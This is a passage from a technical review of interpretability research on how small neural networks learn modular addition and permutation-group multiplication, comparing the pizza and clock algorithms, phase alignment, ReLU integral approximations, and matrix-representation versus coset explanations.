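Only the brackets depend on the inputs, and they are the same for every neuron in the cluster. The cluster therefore receives just two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle, and its pre-activations have rank 2 however many neurons it contains. Across all pairs of inputs, these sums fill a disc, which is the pizza's starting point apart from a factor of two.

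If the phases are independent, nothing combines in this way. The cluster receives four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, and its pre-activations have rank 4. The inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one angle for a and another for b. Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines projects the torus onto the disc.

This projection discards the information that distinguishes one pair of opposite hours from another. On the twelve-hour face, the pair (1, 7) has torus coordinates (0.87, 0.5, −0.87, −0.5) and the pair (2, 8) has (0.5, 0.87, −0.5, −0.87), but both project to (0, 0) on the disc.

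*On the geometry and topology of representations* proposes that networks universally learn the torus or a linear projection of it. This rules out almost nothing for networks with circular embeddings, because any set of weighted sums of the two embeddings at one frequency is a projection of the torus, even if it leaves out one input entirely. The specific claim about the two attention types is more informative because it could easily have been false.

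The theorem can't settle that claim because it assumes simple neurons, which have no second-degree term, and this assumption already excludes the clock. Finding out whether clocks occur requires examining trained networks.

### Discs in trained networks

The most direct test uses the two networks that Zhong and colleagues released, Model A and Model B. Model B has learned attention and is their example of a clock. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In a frequency-17 cluster from Model A and a frequency-21 cluster from Model B, two components explained over 99% of the variance in the first layer's pre-activations, and the points formed a disc in both plots. In an MLP that receives the two embeddings concatenated, four components each explained about 25%, as expected for a torus.

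For simple neurons with waves of equal height, the share of the variance outside the disc is the average of sin²((φ−ψ)/2). If more than 99% of the variance lies inside the disc, the two phases typically differ by no more than about 11°. That also leaves little room for clock terms, which would normally add further directions. So in this cluster, attention had not already added the angles before the neurons acted. But the plot covers only one of Model B's clusters, and in Nanda and colleagues' network only two of the five frequencies seemed to involve multiplication by attention.

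In a broader test, the researchers trained 703 networks of each of four designs to add modulo 59: constant attention, learned attention, an MLP that receives the sum of the embeddings, and an MLP that receives them concatenated. For every neuron, they recorded the input pair that activated it most, which lies on the line a = b if the phases are equal. They then compared the designs by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when the two are identical. The distance between the two attention types was 0.024, or 0.018 when they used the centre of each neuron's activity instead of its peak. An appendix gives 0.034 and 0.021 for the same comparisons. The distance from either attention type to the concatenated MLPs was between 0.17 and 0.21.

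The two attention types therefore align their phases in much the same way. This test can't detect clocks, though, because it measures two phases for each neuron, which assumes that the neuron is simple. The networks were also trained differently. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues trained on all the training pairs at once with strong weight decay, whereas the 703 networks of each design were trained on batches of 59 pairs with much weaker weight decay.

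A final test uses Betti numbers, which count a shape's holes. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop around a hole, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. Across 100 random starting points for networks with one, two and three layers, the first-layer clusters were mostly discs in both attention types and tori in the concatenated MLPs. Later layers contained discs and circles, with slightly fewer discs under learned attention.

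This test could have found a clock, which would appear as a circle in the first layer, but it might miss a weak one. A small clock term would separate the opposite pairs that coincide at the centre of the disc, leaving a small hole there, and the paper reports that its method has trouble finding small holes.

### Clock terms after the first layer

*On the geometry and topology of representations* concludes from these results that the clock is plausible in theory but does not occur naturally. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that clocks are not the main content of the first layer's pre-activations.

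However, an appendix reports that some first-layer neurons in learned-attention networks combine the usual first-degree waves with a second-degree term of the same frequency. The paper interprets this as attention acting as a non-linearity that is too weak to give every neuron such a term. This is a weaker form of the multiplication by attention that Nanda and colleagues described.

In their workshop paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that networks with either type of attention contain pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits. The clock-like terms in the logits are weak evidence for a clock, since the pizza's formula also contains cos(w(a+b−c)). A neuron in a later hidden layer that responds to cos(w(a+b)) represents the angle sum that defines the clock, but the network could have computed that sum through the ReLUs of the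 first layer, without any multiplication by attention.

"Clock" can refer to a representation, the point at angle w(a+b), or to a way of producing it, by multiplying coordinates in the attention heads. The representation is common in deeper networks, but multiplication in the attention heads seems to play a minor part in the networks these two groups examined. Other kinds of network may differ. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports second-degree terms before the activation function in part of an image-generating network, although that network has little in common with a one-layer transformer.

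### Whether the 2023 metrics still separate the networks

If the two attention types were the same, the 2023 metrics should not separate them. Another appendix to *On the geometry and topology of representations* tests this and computes gradient symmetricity over all 59³ triples instead of a sample of 100. On both metrics, the two kinds of MLP fall at opposite extremes, and the two attention types overlap between them.

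The paper's text describes the distance between the attention types as small, but its tables don't support this for gradient symmetricity, where the maximum mean discrepancy between them is 0.77, labeled a very strong difference. For distance irrelevance it is 0.21. Gradient symmetricity therefore separates the two populations quite well and distance irrelevance separates them weakly, but neither metric can classify every individual network.

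The appendix also concludes that both attention types are far from vector addition, which is in tension with the paper's main finding that they share the vector-addition disc. The transformer's design may explain part of the distance from vector addition. Even with constant attention, the residual stream carries the last token's embedding directly to the neurons, so b can enter with a different weight from a.

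The overlap is weaker evidence for a single algorithm than it appears, because it doesn't show that the networks at the two ends of the scale add in the same way. Zhong and colleagues themselves found a pizza with full attention, so a population of learned-attention networks that contains clocks, pizzas and hybrids would also overlap with the constant-attention population.

Model B remains hard to explain. Its distance irrelevance of 0.85 implies that the difference between the inputs accounts for at most 28% of the variance in its correct logits. In a network made only of discs with equal phases, the difference would account for all of it. The appendix attributes the wide range among learned-attention networks to how well their frequencies complement each other and how far their neurons' phases move apart. This may well explain Model B, but the single cluster in the plot has nearly equal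 phases.

### Clock logits without a clock

The phases also explain a result that Zhong and colleagues had left open, the very high distance irrelevance of networks with concatenated inputs. The two waves in a simple neuron can be rewritten as a product:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) = 2 cos((w(a−b) + φ − ψ)/2) × cos((w(a+b) + φ + ψ)/2).

The last factor contains half the sum of the inputs, and the neurons together double that angle, as in the pizza. The factor before it sets how strongly the neuron responds. When the phases are equal, it matches the pizza's factor and is zero for opposite inputs. The neuron responds most strongly to opposite inputs if the phases differ by 180°. In a cluster where all phase differences are equally common, the average strength is 2/π, or about 0.64, for every pair of inputs, so the distance between them no longer matters and the logits follow the clock's formula.

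*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a network of ReLU neurons in which each neuron has independent random phases for the two inputs, and the phase of its output weights is the sum of those two phases. It proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found the same arrangement in trained networks, where the input phases were independent and evenly spread.

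In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks of this general type to add modulo 31 and checked whether any had learned the pizza algorithm. The networks were MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and their two inputs were concatenated. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every network of the main comparison, well above Model B's 0.85.

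They also checked how much the two formulas overlap. On artificial logits, each explained 81% of the variance in the other, so a good fit to one doesn't rule out the other. They therefore fitted the clock terms first and measured how much more variance the pizza terms explained. This added 19 percentage points for artificial pizza logits but at most 0.12 for their trained networks, about what random noise would add.

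The clock terms explained only 57% of the variance in the standard networks' logits, so a large part of the output follows neither formula. The unexplained part had a correlation of only 0.235 between networks trained from different starting points, which suggests that it isn't a second algorithm they share. The fitted clock terms alone classified every unseen pair correctly.

### What counts as the same algorithm

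The three designs group differently depending on where one looks:

| Design | First-layer clusters | Distance irrelevance | Logits resemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Model A) | Disc | 0.17 | Pizza |
| Learned attention (Model B) | Disc, in the cluster examined | 0.85 | Clock |
| Concatenated inputs | Torus | 0.976 to 0.990 | Clock |

Models A and B group together, apart from the concatenated network, when compared by the shape of the first layer, but Model B groups with the concatenated network when compared by the logits. Much of the disagreement follows from this difference. Zhong and colleagues stated in an appendix that the output pattern defines a pizza, not the circuit behind it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* mainly compares the neurons' inputs, so each side can be right about the property it measured.

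McCracken and colleagues discuss this question using neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what problem a system solves, what procedure it follows, and what physically carries it out. Earlier papers used "algorithm" for the computation at a single frequency, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the whole network's strategy. Looking back, they place their approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem at Marr's top level. That level is too general for it, because every network that adds correctly solves the same problem, and their account also specifies sinusoids and a vote among frequencies. But the account doesn't specify how the network produces each vote, which is the step where the clock and the pizza differ.

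Sager and colleagues show that networks using the same algorithm can respond differently to pruning and retraining. They changed the training procedure so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received a learning signal of equal size. The effective number of neurons in use, as estimated from the sizes of their outgoing weights, rose from about 154 to 254 of 256. The networks still passed the checks for the same periodic computation, and test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. The standard networks could have 62% of their neurons removed, starting with the least used, before accuracy dropped below 90%, compared with 20% for the networks trained with equal signals. The standard networks also learned subtraction faster, in 640 passes through the data instead of 1,540.

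It is therefore more useful to judge a shared description by what it predicts. When only one circle is left, Model A fails at particular differences between the inputs and Model B doesn't. Knowing that both networks add up votes from several frequencies isn't enough to predict this. Someone who also knew the neurons' phases would have a much better chance, since equal phases produce the pizza's weak spots and evenly spread phases remove them.

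The evidence best supports treating the networks as one family in which phase alignment varies. This fits the weak version of the universality hypothesis, that networks converge on the same broad methods, better than the strong version, because a disc and a torus are different internal representations. It also makes the pizza a much weaker counterexample, though the distinction between the pizza and the clock is still useful. Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and Sager and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still treat the pizza as a separate algorithm that a network can be tested for.

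## How the hidden layer carries out modular addition

Zhong and colleagues showed that the hidden layer of a pizza network doubles an angle, from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b), but not how its ReLU neurons do this. *Modular addition without black-boxes* shows that the neurons do this by together approximating an integral.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The main network in that paper is a one-layer transformer with constant attention and 512 neurons. It adds modulo 59, mostly using the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Almost every neuron has one main frequency. Its pre-activation is cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ) multiplied by the pizza algorithm's factor, cos(w(a−b)/2). The phase φ differs between neurons, but all neurons at the same frequency share the pizza factor. Each neuron's weight to the logit for answer c is cos(wc + ψ). After training, the output phase ψ is almost exactly twice the input phase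 φ.

Leaving out the shared factor, each neuron therefore adds

ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit for c. Adding up many such neurons resembles estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. A neuron's phase sets the position of its rectangle, the expression above sets the height, and the overall size of the neuron's weights sets the width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral over all phases from −π to π:

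∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)).

Multiplied by the size of the shared factor, this is the pizza's logit.

To see why the identity holds, measure each phase from the angle of the input by writing θ = φ + w(a+b)/2. A full turn covers the same phases wherever it starts, so the limits can stay as they are. The output wave becomes cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)), which expands to

cos(2θ) cos(w(a+b−c)) + sin(2θ) sin(w(a+b−c)).

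The sine part integrates to zero because its values at θ and −θ cancel. That leaves cos(w(a+b−c)) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ), which is 2/3. The ReLU cuts off the negative half of the wave, which creates a component at twice the frequency, and the output weights pick out that component.

A negative shared factor moves every θ by 180° and every 2θ by 360°, so the result is the same.

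Five neurons are enough to show how the sum approximates the integral. For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, the input angle w(a+b)/2 is 210°. Neurons with phases 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288° receive −0.87, 0.21, 0.99, 0.41 and −0.74, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. The other three neurons have weights of −0.91, 0.98 and −0.67 to the answer 2, so the total is −0.19 + 0.97 − 0.27 = 0.51. Each neuron represents a fifth of the circle, so multiplying the total by 2π/5 ≈ 1.26 gives an estimate of 0.64, compared with 0.67 for the integral.

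| Evenly spaced phases | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 1.57 | Answer 4 (wrong) |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.55 | Answer 2 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.57 | Answer 2 |
| Integral | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 | Answer 2 |

The phases in the trained network are less regular, but there are more than a hundred of them at frequency 12. The gaps between neighbouring phases at that frequency average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about the same as for points placed on the circle at random.

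### How good the approximation is

In a check of every input, the network's sums differed from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. The paper also derives a limit on this error without checking each input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude, so the curve can't differ from a rectangle's height by more than twice the distance from that neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly doubled, gives a limit that holds for all a, b and c.

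The work needed to compute this limit grows with the number of neurons plus the modulus, here 512 + 59. The work needed to run every pair of inputs through every neuron grows with 512 × 59², or about 1.8 million. The limit also gets tighter with more neurons. For N evenly spaced phases, the rectangle part of the limit would be 2π²/N, so doubling the number of neurons would halve that part.

The limits on the error were 48% to 70% of the integral's size, depending on the frequency. They are much larger than the true error because the method can't account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles without much more computation. A limit below 100% is still informative, because ignoring the neurons and guessing zero would guarantee a limit of 100%.

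These percentages apply only to the absolute-value half of ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. For the whole ReLU, an appendix reports error limits that are smaller than the error from guessing zero at three of the four frequencies. At frequency 12, the limit is 0.55, which is larger than the integral's average size of 0.42. The calculation also leaves out some smaller terms, such as the signal that bypasses the neurons, so it is not yet a compact proof, which would guarantee a minimum accuracy for the whole network.

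The pattern is common but not universal. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, excluding neurons dominated by a constant. Another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. Of the 100 networks, 78 showed clear phase doubling at all the main frequencies, and 54 had roughly evenly distributed phases. Across the same 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of network-frequency combinations.

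### Pizzas with clock-like logits

Networks with constant attention should have logits that follow the pizza formula, but in the main network the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula only 86%. When the researchers counted only the contribution from the absolute-value half of the ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%.

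The rest comes from a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, so a neuron at frequency 12 also responds slightly at 24. The linear half of the ReLU cancels out for the main wave but passes the second wave on to the logits, where it corrects for nearly opposite inputs in the same way as Zhong and colleagues' accompanying pizzas. About 84% of the neurons in the other trained networks had this second wave.

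The clock formula can reach a 98% fit to the logits of a network that uses the pizza algorithm with second waves. This weakens the argument that the formula's 95% fit to Nanda and colleagues' main network rules out the pizza algorithm there.

### Many noisy votes

The integral describes what many neurons do together. A single neuron adds poorly, as *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows for an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons trained on all 529 sums modulo 23. The paper found the same pattern of single frequencies, doubled phases and phases spread around the circle, though its network used all 11 available frequencies.

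The paper's theory replaces ReLU with squaring to keep the algebra exact. The trained network stays at 100% accuracy when x² or x⁴ replaces ReLU, but drops to about 4%, which is chance level, with x or x³. So the useful part of ReLU is its even component, which has the same value for x and −x.

With squaring, a neuron's contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

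Only cos(w(a+b−c)) reliably favours the correct answer. The term 2cos(wc + 2φ) is twice as large and doesn't depend on the inputs, so a single neuron tends to favour the same answers whatever the sum is. But the neuron's phase appears only in the two unwanted terms. In a group of four equally strong neurons with phases 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, those terms cancel exactly and the useful ones add up, which the paper calls majority voting.

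The paper's proof assumes that every frequency has the same number of neurons, all neurons are equally strong and the phases are balanced. It shows that the correct answer then gets the highest logit and that, if the inputs a and b differ, there are two false peaks about half as high at 2a and 2b. For 8 + 6 modulo 23, the logits are proportional to 10.5 for the correct answer 14, 4.75 for 16 and 12, and −1 for everything else. Larger weights widen these gaps until the network gives 14 a probability close to 1.

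The network's accuracy depends heavily on how varied its neurons' frequencies and phases are. The researchers built networks with 128 neurons each and measured the loss, which would be 3.14 for a uniform guess among 23 answers. The loss was 1.64 with a single frequency, 0.029 with four, and practically zero with all 11. With all 11 frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than guessing.

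Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured how noisy the votes are in ReLU networks that add modulo 97. Each neuron has separate phases for a and b, and its output phase is their sum, which is double the input phase when the two are equal. With cosine weights and random phases, a neuron adds 0.135 to the correct logit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The signal grows with the number of neurons but the noise grows only with its square root, so adding neurons makes up for the noise. Networks that Swaroop built with these weights and phases got 4% of sums right with 16 neurons, 75% with 128 and 99.99% with 512.

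Swaroop also replaced all the weights in trained networks with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases. For an ordinary network, accuracy remained above 99.9%. Networks trained with 30% wrong labels had scored 0.4% on unseen pairs, but they scored 95.8% when square waves replaced the input weights and cosines replaced the output weights. This is good evidence that the frequencies and phases contain most of the algorithm.

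The exact shape of the waves seems to matter less. The input weights in Swaroop's trained networks were close to square waves, which jump between two values, whereas earlier accounts described smooth cosines. A square wave contains odd multiples of its main frequency, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports small amounts of these multiples in ReLU neurons that started with a single frequency.

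### How a neuron gets its frequency

A neuron's initial weights are random, so they contain every frequency to some degree. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, these frequencies compete during training. Let α be the strength of a frequency in the neuron's input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D = 2φ − ψ the distance of the output phase from the doubled input phase. If all the weights start small, neurons hardly affect one another, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron. Each frequency then approximately follows

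dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D.

A frequency grows fastest when D is near zero, and it shrinks while D is more than 90° from zero. Training also pushes D towards zero, which explains the phase doubling.

The growth rates in these equations contain products of strengths, so a small initial advantage becomes a large one. Suppose two quantities each grow at a rate equal to their own square, starting at 1 and 0.8. When the larger one reaches 100, the smaller one is only at 3.8. In the same way, the frequency that starts out strong and well aligned outgrows the others. The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism and proves that when all frequencies start equally strong, the best-aligned one comes to dominate with high probability.

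That proof assumes squaring neurons and small initial weights, and it describes the weights in terms of sinusoids from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* instead derives the sinusoids from the training data. Increasing a by 1 shifts every answer by 1, and sinusoids are the patterns that such a shift changes only in phase. In its analysis, weight decay also removes frequencies that grow too slowly. In a small test with 50 neurons and modulus 7, only about half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency. For 93% of those, the dominant frequency matched the one predicted by the simplified equations.

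### A neuron that learns no frequency

Memana proved in August 2026 that a neuron need not settle on one frequency at all. The proof uses a network with a single ReLU neuron, trained without weight decay on the full addition table for a prime modulus of at least 5. The neuron is initially active only for the input pair (0, 0), and its output weight counts against the correct answer, 0. Training reduces the error by lowering the neuron's activity to zero. The neuron then outputs zero for every pair, so its weights stop changing.

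At that point, the input weights are the same for every number except 0. This single spike contains all frequencies equally, so each has a share of 2/(p−1), or about 9% for p = 23. An appendix describes another case, in which the neuron stays active but memorises one entry of the table, again with all frequencies present equally. Both outcomes have a positive probability under ordinary random starting weights.

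That probability may be tiny. Both constructions require exactly one active pair at the start, which has a chance below one in 7,000 when p = 23 and the weights are normally distributed. Other starting points might fail too, but the theorem shows only that a lone neuron does not always settle on a frequency.

Width is the most obvious difference from the networks that *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes. A network with one neuron can't solve the task, so even after perfect training its neuron isn't part of a working algorithm, while a network of 512 can work without any one of its neurons. Swaroop's networks contained some neurons without a clear frequency, and switching them off changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average. Memana notes that an earlier theorem on how these frequencies emerge requires at least 4(p−1) neurons, or 88 for p = 23.

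Besides width, the two results differ in activation function and initial weights. Both of Memana's constructions depend on the flat part of the ReLU, where a neuron's gradient is zero, and squaring has no flat part. The competition theorem also requires small initial weights, while Memana's doesn't. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they show that training tends to make a neuron prefer one frequency under certain conditions, but the task doesn't require it.

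### A missing step supplied

The integral completes the pizza explanation, since Zhong and colleagues' formula now follows from the neurons' phases. It may well also explain how the ReLUs in Nanda and colleagues' network compute the products that attention doesn't supply, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* tested it only on networks with constant attention.

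## Group multiplication: matrix representations or cosets

Addition modulo 113 is the operation of one particular group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued that small networks learn an algorithm that works for any finite group, and that the clock algorithm is one case of it, even though the clock seems to depend on properties of angles that other groups lack. A year later, another team trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it uses a different algorithm.

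Both teams worked mainly with S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two of these permutations, a and b, and must output ab, the single permutation that has the same effect as applying b and then a. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

### Permutations as matrices

Take three objects, x, y and z. Let b swap the objects in places 1 and 3, and let a swap those in places 1 and 2. Then b turns x, y, z into z, y, x, and a turns that into y, z, x.

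A grid of numbers, or matrix, can encode each permutation. Every row contains a single 1, which marks the place from which that position takes its object. Multiplying the matrix for a by the matrix for b gives the matrix for ab:

```
0 1 0     0 0 1     0 1 0
1 0 0  ×  0 1 0  =  0 0 1
0 0 1     1 0 0     1 0 0
```

The top row of the result has its 1 in the second column because place 1 ends up with y, which started in place 2.

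A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every member a of a group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal. For a permutation matrix, the trace is the number of objects that stay in place. With three objects, it is 3 for the identity (which moves nothing), 1 for a swap, and 0 for a permutation that moves all three.

The trace can therefore show whether a candidate answer c is correct. If c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, then abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab. In the example, the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is 3 for the correct c, 1 for three of the wrong candidates and 0 for the other two.

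These 3 × 3 matrices are larger than necessary. Every permutation leaves a row of three equal objects unchanged, so one of the three dimensions carries no information about the permutation. Splitting it off leaves 2 × 2 matrices that can't be split further, which makes them an irreducible representation, or irrep.

The 5 × 5 permutation matrices of S5 split in the same way, leaving the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard irrep. The trace of each 4 × 4 matrix is the number of objects its permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The sign irrep assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. S5 has seven irreps, including a trivial one that assigns 1 to every permutation and is useless for this task.

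### Scoring answers by the trace

In the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, the embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b). The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab). The output weights contain ρ(c⁻¹) for every candidate c, and the logit for c is

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹)).

No matrix in a representation has a larger trace than the identity, so the correct answer always gets the highest logit, though other answers can tie with it. The sign irrep, for example, gives the same logit to all 60 permutations with the correct sign. Networks can add the traces from several irreps, just as the clock adds cosines from several frequencies.

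For modular addition, the relevant irreps are 2 × 2 rotation matrices, one for each frequency. The trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is then 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the clock's logit. The trigonometric identities in Nanda and colleagues' account are the rule for multiplying two rotation matrices, written out entry by entry.

### Evidence for the matrix algorithm

The main network has no attention. It has separate embeddings for the left and right permutations, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and 120 logits. Chughtai and colleagues trained it on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and offered four kinds of evidence:

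- The logits resembled traces. Their correlation was 0.767 with the standard irrep's trace, 0.509 with the sign irrep's, and zero with the others. The two traces together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.
- The embeddings and output weights worked as lookup tables for matrices. The standard and sign irreps have 17 matrix entries between them. Weighted sums of these entries accounted for practically all of the variance in the embeddings and 94% of it in the output weights.
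- The hidden layer contained the product. Of the 128 neurons, 119 handled only the standard irrep, seven handled only the sign irrep, and two never fired. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the 4 × 4 matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' outputs with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.
- Ablations had the expected effects. Removing the standard irrep's ρ(ab) from the neurons' outputs raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for guessing uniformly. Replacing the relevant outputs with exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

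This account does not explain how the network multiplies. Finding ρ(ab) in the hidden layer shows only that the network has computed something about the product. Entries of ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons' outputs. Another 76.7% depended on a alone or b alone, and the algorithm left the remaining 12.1% unexplained.

Chughtai and colleagues derived the multiplication only for the sign irrep. If s and t are each 1 or −1, then

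|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st,

and two ReLU neurons can produce each absolute value. They expected larger matrices to work similarly. An appendix gives a ReLU formula for multiplying entries that are −1, 0 or 1, but it requires a constant term in each neuron's input, which their main network didn't have.

How well the traces matched the logits also varied more than the main result implies. An appendix lists four S5 networks of this design, and the traces explained 84.8% of the variance in one but only 39.1%, 59.3% and 59.9% in the others. Chughtai and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, since ReLUs can only approximate the multiplication and leave unwanted terms. They may be right, but without a derivation of the multiplication step, it is hard to tell whether those terms are by-products of the approximation or signs of another algorithm.

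### The verdict on universality

Chughtai and colleagues then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, using four random seeds for each combination of architecture and group. The groups included the permutations of six objects, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and two cyclic groups. In all 56 networks, they found the same overall pattern of irreps in the embeddings, neurons and output weights.

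The irreps a network used were much less predictable. Among 50 S5 networks that differed only in their random seed, most used the sign and standard irreps, but some used others. The number of irreps also varied. None used the six-dimensional irrep. Transformers used fewer irreps than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer irreps with smaller matrices. Dimension partly predicted the choice, and the sign irrep consistently appeared first in training. But some networks used five-dimensional irreps, and the standard irrep was much more common than the other four-dimensional one, even though the latter performs better for the same total size of weights.

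They concluded that the evidence supports weak but not strong universality, since every network seemed to follow one general algorithm but the particular circuits differed. Studying only their main network would have revealed just two of the six useful irreps of S5. They suggested that researchers could instead study many networks to compile a "periodic table" of possible features. Their conclusion depends on having identified the common algorithm correctly, which the next team disputed.

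### A neuron that detects a coset

Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2024) recreated the set-up and trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. They first looked at the inputs each neuron receives from the left and right permutations before the ReLU. These inputs took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset of some subgroup.

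For example, the 24 permutations that fix position 1 form a subgroup of S5. Its cosets divide all 120 permutations into five sets of 24, according to which position supplies the object that ends up in position 1. Multiplying from the other side, the subgroup that fixes position 5 gives cosets that group the permutations by where they send object 5.

Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that uses these two sortings, one for each input:

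| Place k | Left input, if a fills place 1 from place k | Right input, if b puts object 5 in place k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Since b acts first, object 5 ends up in place 1 only if b puts it in the place whose contents a then moves to place 1. In that case, both inputs are in the same row of the table and add up to zero. If that place is 3, the total is 0 + 0. If it is 4, the total is 2 − 2. If b puts object 5 in a different place from the one a uses to fill place 1, the total isn't zero.

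The permutations that put object 5 in place 1 form a coset that belongs to both sortings. Stander and colleagues call it the shared coset. The neuron's total is zero exactly when the product ab lies in it.

The ReLU makes this signal ambiguous because it outputs zero for both zero and negative totals. If a fills place 1 from place 2 and b puts object 5 in place 4, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, and the neuron fires. If the two places are reversed, the total is −4, and the neuron does not fire even though the product is still outside the shared coset. Of the 25 combinations, ten give a positive total, ten a negative one and five give zero. The product is therefore outside the shared coset whenever the neuron fires, but it is also outside in ten of the 15 combinations where the neuron does not fire.

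A second neuron with all the signs reversed covers the missing ten combinations. The two outputs add up to the absolute value of the total, which is zero only when object 5 is in place 1.

### Identifying a permutation with 25 facts

There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of an object and a place. The answers determine the permutation, because they show which object is in each place. Five of the correct answers are yes and 20 are no. Writing them in a 5 × 5 grid, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, gives the permutation matrix of ab.

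Whenever a neuron fires, it can lower the logits of all candidates that have the excluded object in the excluded place, so the network doesn't need to look up the answer in this grid. This never lowers the correct candidate's logit. Every wrong candidate misplaces at least two objects, since it is impossible to misplace only one, so the answers to at least two of the 25 questions count against it. With paired neurons, the network would detect these errors.

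Stander and colleagues report that the output weights follow this scheme almost exactly. They also found circuits based on other subgroups, including the 20-member subgroup they noticed first. With enough neurons, a subgroup other than the even permutations can solve the whole task in the same way. The even permutations give only the sign, and the two teams agree on this part. Every network had at least two neurons for the sign.

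### How many neurons fit

To measure how well a neuron fits, Stander and colleagues defined a concentration score for a neuron's input and a subgroup:

score = (sum of the variances within each coset) / (variance over the whole group).

The score is zero if the input is constant on every coset. One neuron's left input had a score of 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and less than 0.00001 after 130,000, while its overall variance rose from 5.23 to 9.06. The input's values had become nearly identical within each coset and further apart between cosets.

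They searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 subgroups of S6 for the best match to each neuron. Over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1. For a subgroup with five cosets, a score below 1 means that the coset explains more than 80% of the variance, so the threshold is not very strict. Most neurons scored far lower, below one millionth.

Removing the neurons with scores of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two still reached 99% and 98%. This is a weak test, because fewer than one neuron in 100 scored that badly. In a stricter test that kept only the neurons scoring below one in ten million, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still had perfect accuracy, although many other networks failed. The most concentrated neurons therefore account for much of the networks' accuracy, but these ablations can't show that they do so by detecting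 shared cosets.

### Breaking the circuit on purpose

Stander and colleagues considered such evidence insufficient and changed the networks in ways for which their explanation made specific predictions. These are the averages over 128 S5 networks:

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of the left input | 0% | 22.39 |
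| Reverse the sign of the right input | 0% | 22.36 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

The noise in the last three rows has a standard deviation of 1.

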